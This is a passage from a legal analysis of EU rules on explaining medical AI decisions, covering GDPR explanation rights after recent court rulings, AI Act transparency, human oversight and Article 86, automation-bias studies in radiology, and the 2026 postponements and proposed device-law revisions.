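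The 2023 paper's forecast was therefore too cautious. It correctly predicted that the Court would not require disclosure of the full algorithm, but a list of average weights will probably no longer be enough. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting was a small global explanation, and it left the customer unable to understand the refusal. The Court held that if the company had in fact used a different profile, it must explain how it arrived at that result.

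For credit profiling, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed such "counterfactual" explanations in a 2018 article to help people without opening the black box. If the alarm threshold is 0.60, the sepsis patient's score of 0.82 triggers an alarm. High lactate contributed 0.30, so without that effect the score would have been 0.52 and no alarm would have sounded. Low blood pressure contributed 0.21, so without that effect the score would have been 0.61 and the alarm would still have sounded. The patient learns that the alarm depended on the lactate test, but not whether the model gives lactate a medically sensible weight.

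The words "actually applied" could cause trouble for hospitals that rely on tools that only approximate a black box, because the judgment does not support the idea that a plausible explanation is enough.

Trade secrets do not defeat the right either. An organisation that wants to withhold information must hand it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case. An Austrian provision that generally denied access to protect business secrets was incompatible with the GDPR. The hospital usually owes the patient the explanation, but the manufacturer holds the information, so a hospital buying software needs a contract that obliges the manufacturer to provide it.

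The Court largely reached the result that Selbst and Powles had argued for. Wachter and colleagues were still right that recital 71 creates no right by itself, because the Court derived the right from Article 15 and used the recital only to support its reading. Relying on Article 15 also fits Schneeberger's thesis, which had rejected Article 22 as a comprehensive basis for explanations. For the Viewpoint, the Court's method matters as much as the outcome. The Court interpreted a vague phrase in light of the fundamental right to data protection in Article 8 of the Charter, which the GDPR serves, and a private company has to give fuller explanations as a result.

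### The doctor who follows the score

The right recognised in 2025 applies to decisions under Article 22, and most doctors would say they make the decision themselves. SCHUFA weakens that answer. The German credit agency argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks decided. The Court disagreed, because the banks drew "strongly" on the scores, and a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the customer could get no explanation from the agency, and the bank would usually be unable to give one. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, concluded that the agency, not just the lender, has to comply with Article 22.

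Suppose a hospital with too few intensive care beds uses the sepsis score to allocate them, and over a year its doctors depart from the score for two of 400 patients. A patient who did not get a bed could argue that the score played the same determining role as the credit score did in SCHUFA. The hospital could answer that its doctors examined every patient and agreed with an accurate system. The rate of agreement is consistent with both accounts. It would be more useful to know whether doctors saw the patient before the score, how long they took, and whether they had the authority and knowledge to overrule it.

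There are also reasons to distinguish the two settings. The Court was worried about a gap in protection when one organisation produces the score and another makes the decision. A hospital that runs the software itself controls both, so the patient knows whom to ask. A doctor also has a professional duty to examine the patient, which a bank clerk does not have towards a borrower. The gap could reappear if an outside company scores patients for its own purposes and sends the results to hospitals.

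If SCHUFA were extended to hospitals, so that the sepsis score itself counted as an automated decision based on health data, the hospital would need explicit consent or a specific law. But a patient with sepsis may be unconscious, and the restriction on health data has no exception for emergencies. A court that saw this would probably try hard to find that the doctor made the decision. That seems right when the doctor does decide, but if staff only follow the score, the better solution is a statute that permits the practice and sets safeguards.

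Even if Article 22 does not apply, patients can request their personal data under Article 15, including a score that the hospital has generated about them, and can ask the doctor for reasons under national law. Neither right guarantees an explanation of how the model produced the score. The AI Act's right to an explanation covers some decisions in which a human takes part.

### Article 22 remains in force

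The EU may soon change these rules. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to amend the GDPR and other digital laws. The law firm Steptoe expected the proposal to loosen some transparency requirements and "significantly alter" the EU's approach to automated decisions. The Commission wanted to reword Article 22 as a list of conditions under which such decisions are lawful, and to clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

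None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that talks with the Parliament were still to come. The wider contract exception would mainly help lenders and other businesses that do not need health data. While the separate restriction on health data remains, a hospital that wants a machine to decide alone will still need the patient's explicit consent or a law that allows it.

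## Explainability and human oversight in the AI Act

Most medical AI only advises a doctor, so the GDPR's rules on automated decisions often don't cover it. The AI Act does, because it regulates how companies design high-risk systems, regardless of who makes the final decision. Schneeberger, Holzinger and five co-authors examined the draft Act in their 2023 paper, after the European Parliament adopted its amendments that June. They wanted to know whether developers would have to build in explanation techniques, such as one that lists the factors behind a patient's sepsis score.

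The confusion of terms that gave the paper its title begins in ethics guidelines. The OECD put transparency and explainability into one principle without clearly separating them, while the Commission's expert group treated explainability as one part of transparency, alongside traceability and communication. Such differences do little harm in guidelines, but in a statute they may lead a company to misread the law and have to take its product off the market.

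### What "sufficiently transparent" requires

Article 13 of the draft required high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. It defined neither transparency nor interpretation and did not mention explainability. Holzinger, Stöger and Schneeberger concluded that the draft left unclear whether developers needed explanation techniques and, if so, whether a local or a global explanation would be sufficient. A study for the Commission had suggested that documentation and training materials could be enough.

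On a modest reading of Article 13, a doctor can interpret the sepsis score of 0.82 if the instructions state that 70 of every 100 patients with similar scores had sepsis. On a more demanding reading, the doctor must also be able to see that high lactate and low blood pressure raised this patient's score. A black box can meet the modest standard with good instructions, but it needs additional tools to meet the demanding one.

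The member states proposed replacing "interpret" with "understand", which the authors found equally vague. They preferred Parliament's definition of transparency, which would have required providers to use all available technical means, in line with the state of the art, to make a system's output interpretable. Explanation techniques could then have become mandatory as they matured. The authors called this a very important step, but noted that Parliament also seemed satisfied if users understood only in general how the system worked.

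The negotiators dropped Parliament's definition. The enacted wording, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, keeps "sufficiently transparent" and "interpret", and the Act's list of definitions still omits transparency. The enacted article adds that the instructions for use must describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information that helps explain its output. The words "where applicable" imply that some high-risk systems will have no such capabilities, which favours the modest reading.

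That reading is easier to accept for some devices than others. A radiologist who doubts a system's result can look at the scan again. A doctor who receives a risk score calculated from 40 laboratory values has no such check, and may be unable to use the score appropriately without seeing which values mattered. Article 13 requires an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency, so a court could require more for the risk score than for the scan result.

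### How the doctor's diagnosis dropped out of Article 86

The authors also objected that the draft served doctors but not patients. A system rarely puts only its professional users at risk, yet the draft gave patients no new right to information. Article 13 still addresses only deployers, such as hospitals.

Parliament had tried to fill this gap with a right to explanation, which the 2023 paper welcomed. Anyone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output could have asked about the system's role, the main parameters of the decision and the related input data. The authors gave a doctor's diagnosis as an example. They thought the right could require a local explanation.

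The right became Article 86, but it no longer covers that example. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it applies only to high-risk systems "listed in Annex III", except critical infrastructure. Most AI medical devices are high-risk under Annex I instead. A patient whose doctor relied on such a device therefore has no right under Article 86 to learn what part it played. Hospes and colleagues, including Schneeberger, compared the two versions and found that only a narrow scope remained.

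Annex III does list some uses in health care. Its point 5, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes health and life insurance pricing, emergency calls and emergency patient triage. It also covers decisions on eligibility for essential public services, including health care. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples that show where the boundary lies:

| Use of the AI system | High-risk under Annex III, point 5? |
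|---|---|
| Deciding who is eligible for preventive screening, such as mammograms | Yes |
| Identifying people who need preventive care, without affecting their access to it | No |
| Setting health insurance premiums | Yes |
| Checking health insurance claims | No |
| Ranking patients in an emergency department, without any diagnostic function | Yes |
| Transcribing emergency calls | No |
| Summarising medical reports for an official who decides on benefits and must review them | Listed, but exempt as a narrow task |

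The results can seem arbitrary. Under Article 86, a woman can ask for an explanation if a public authority's system excludes her from breast screening, but not if another system wrongly reads her mammogram as healthy, although that mistake may harm her more.

Triage is harder to classify. The Commission's example concerns systems with no diagnostic function, but a system that ranks emergency patients by their probability of sepsis has one, so it is also a medical device. The 2026 regulation amending the AI Act recognises that one system can fall under both Annex III and the device rules. Article 86 does not exclude a listed system merely because it is also a device, so a patient could reasonably argue that they are entitled to an explanation.

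Where Article 86 applies, it goes further than the GDPR by covering decisions that a human makes based on the system's output. A recital refers to decisions "mainly" based on the output, but Hospes and colleagues give priority to the article and consider it enough if the output was relevant and not merely subordinate. The organisation must then explain what the system contributed, how far its staff could depart from the output, and whether they did.

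It must also explain the "main elements" of the decision, a phrase that replaced Parliament's "main parameters" and "related input data". Hospes and colleagues argue that people still need to know the input data, because it would be hard to challenge a decision without it. They report that Philipp Hacker, a legal scholar, does not generally read the article as requiring organisations to show which features influenced the output most. They think it does require this, since the weight of a feature can reveal discrimination. The Act sets no deadline for an answer, and they recommend using the GDPR's normal limit of one month.

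Some commentators defend the narrow scope on the grounds that Articles 13 and 14 already require transparency and oversight. Hospes and colleagues rightly answer that neither article obliges a hospital to explain anything to a patient. Patients are therefore left to depend on their doctor's duties under national law. The vague wording of Article 13 affects them because it helps determine how much their doctor knows about the system.

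### Doctors who trust the system too much

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

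Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category in about 80% of cases when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still fell from 82% to 46%.

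The 2023 paper treated the draft of Article 14 as another reason to provide explanation tools. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether such tools protect against bad advice in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The highlights could have warned the clinicians that the model was relying on irrelevant features, but they did little to protect accuracy.

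Both experiments took place outside normal clinical work, and the researchers chose the errors. The results do not mean that doctors do worse with AI overall. In a Swedish screening trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers than the usual two readers, with 44% fewer readings. A good system can improve care even if doctors catch few of its mistakes, but the improvement then comes from the system rather than the oversight.

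In a 2025 editorial on whether human oversight is still possible, Holzinger, Zatloukal and Müller concluded that complete oversight may no longer be viable in some contexts, but that well-placed human interventions and careful design could still preserve accountability and safety. This aim is more modest than what many people would read into Article 14. It is probably compatible with the text, which requires measures "commensurate with the risks" and does not demand that someone check every output. However, a provider could not lawfully sell a system for a high-risk use if nobody could oversee it effectively in any form.

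Hospitals could also measure whether oversight works by mixing old scans on which the system failed with new ones and counting how many of the errors radiologists catch. If a system misses 6 of every 100 tumours and radiologists find 3 of those 6 themselves, oversight halves the number of missed tumours, but it has no effect if they always follow the system. Article 14 does not expressly require such a test, although a hospital would learn more about oversight from it than from requiring a doctor to sign every report.

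### Leaving the details to standards bodies

The EU expected technical standards to settle much of what Articles 13 and 14 leave open. The Commission asks private European organisations, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a "harmonised" standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers. Providers may use another method, but must then show that it is good enough.

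Standards can be more precise than a statute. The 2023 paper cites one definition from discussions of draft standards that described explainability as a system's capability to "correctly produce the reasons for its own behavior". The word "correctly" would exclude explanations that merely sound plausible, but nothing in Article 13 clearly excludes them.

The authors nevertheless disliked giving these standards bodies so much power. Standards cost money, which is hardest on small developers. Large companies can lobby for definitions that suit them, few scientists take part, and voters have less control than they have over legislation. The authors worried that a private committee might in effect decide what counts as an explanation.

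They proposed that researchers agree on a vocabulary of their own. Organisers would collect the main definitions of terms such as explanation, transparency and "causability", a word Holzinger had coined for how well an explanation conveys causes to a human expert. The people who wrote those definitions and participants in relevant conferences would rate each one for precision, clarity and comprehensiveness. The organisers would then combine the ratings, share the results and repeat the vote until opinions converged.

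This might well produce better definitions, and a standards committee would find it harder to ignore a broad scientific consensus than a single paper. It would do little for democratic control, because conference participants are no more accountable to patients than the committee is. A vote also cannot settle how much a patient ought to be told, which is partly a question of values.

Two later developments address some of the criticism. The enacted Act requires those involved in standardisation to seek a balanced representation of interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice held that the Commission could not refuse the public access to harmonised standards on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law. The same reasoning should apply to standards for AI, which would weaken the objection about cost.

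The larger problem has been delay. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC's draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, is part of this work. When the EU amended the Act in July 2026, it cited the delay as a reason for postponing the duties themselves.

### The postponement to August 2028

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It is separate from the proposal to amend the GDPR. It delays the start of the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delays those for medical devices and other Annex I products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

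Many devices will remain outside these duties for longer. If a manufacturer lawfully sells the first unit of a model before August 2028, it can continue to sell identical units without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, and this may include software for some public hospitals. A private clinic could keep using an older system indefinitely. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to release products early and avoid major redesigns, even when a redesign would make the system easier to understand.

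Article 86 is not in the postponed part of the Act, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply to Annex III until December 2027. Until then, someone who invokes the right under Article 86 will probably fail because no system meets the legal definition of high-risk.

The Omnibus also softened the duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now support their employees' "AI literacy" but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it. Deployers of high-risk systems still have a separate duty to assign oversight to competent and trained people. For hospitals that use medical devices, this duty begins in August 2028.

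By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already gives equal or better protection, so that the corresponding duties under the AI Act, including those in Articles 13 and 14, can be limited. The overall level of protection must not fall, so it should be difficult to drop the provision on automation bias, which has no equivalent in the MDR.

### Whether medical devices will leave the Act

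The industry wanted much more than this. Under the Act, products in Section A of Annex I must meet the high-risk requirements directly, while products in Section B are subject to only a few of its provisions and product legislation covers the rest. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published that December to revise the MDR and IVDR, would move medical devices from Section A to Section B.

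Parliament supported the same move in the Omnibus negotiations. Medical Device Network reported a large majority for it on 26 March 2026. The member states wanted to keep both sets of rules, and MedTech Europe acknowledged that this position "ultimately prevailed". The Omnibus moved only machinery. The trade association then regarded the revision of the MDR and IVDR as the "critical vehicle" for its remaining concerns.

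MedTech Europe's *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026) fully supports the Commission's aim of streamlining device regulation. The case for lighter rules is that manufacturers already need a notified body's approval, a risk management system and detailed instructions for use. A second statute with similar requirements adds paperwork and may lead to conflicting interpretations. Small companies may then delay a useful product or sell it elsewhere first, and patients are worse off if a safe device reaches them two years late.

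The complaint about duplication is fair for quality management and documentation, but less convincing for risks specific to AI. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, the Act complements product legislation by addressing problems such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency.

Much therefore depends on what would replace the Act's requirements. The law firm Gleiss Lutz explains that the Commission would have to take those requirements into account when adopting further rules under the MDR. For machinery, by contrast, the Omnibus obliges the Commission to adopt rules with a consistent level of protection that must apply by August 2028. An expert quoted by Medical Device Network welcomed the integration of AI rules into the MDR but expected a "disorderly transition" first.

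The German Medical Association (2026) asked the legislators in July either to delete the move to Section B or to write the high-risk requirements into the MDR, together with the Act's duties for deployers. Those duties fall on hospitals and medical practices, so the doctors were asking to keep obligations that bind their own profession. The second option would also meet much of the industry's complaint, because manufacturers would deal with a single law. Doctors would still be entitled to systems whose output they can interpret and override.

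The revision is not yet law. Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the full Parliament would vote in December. The member states must also agree, and they opposed the same move earlier in the year. If they accept the move and the revision takes effect before August 2028, Articles 13 and 14 will never have applied directly to medical devices.
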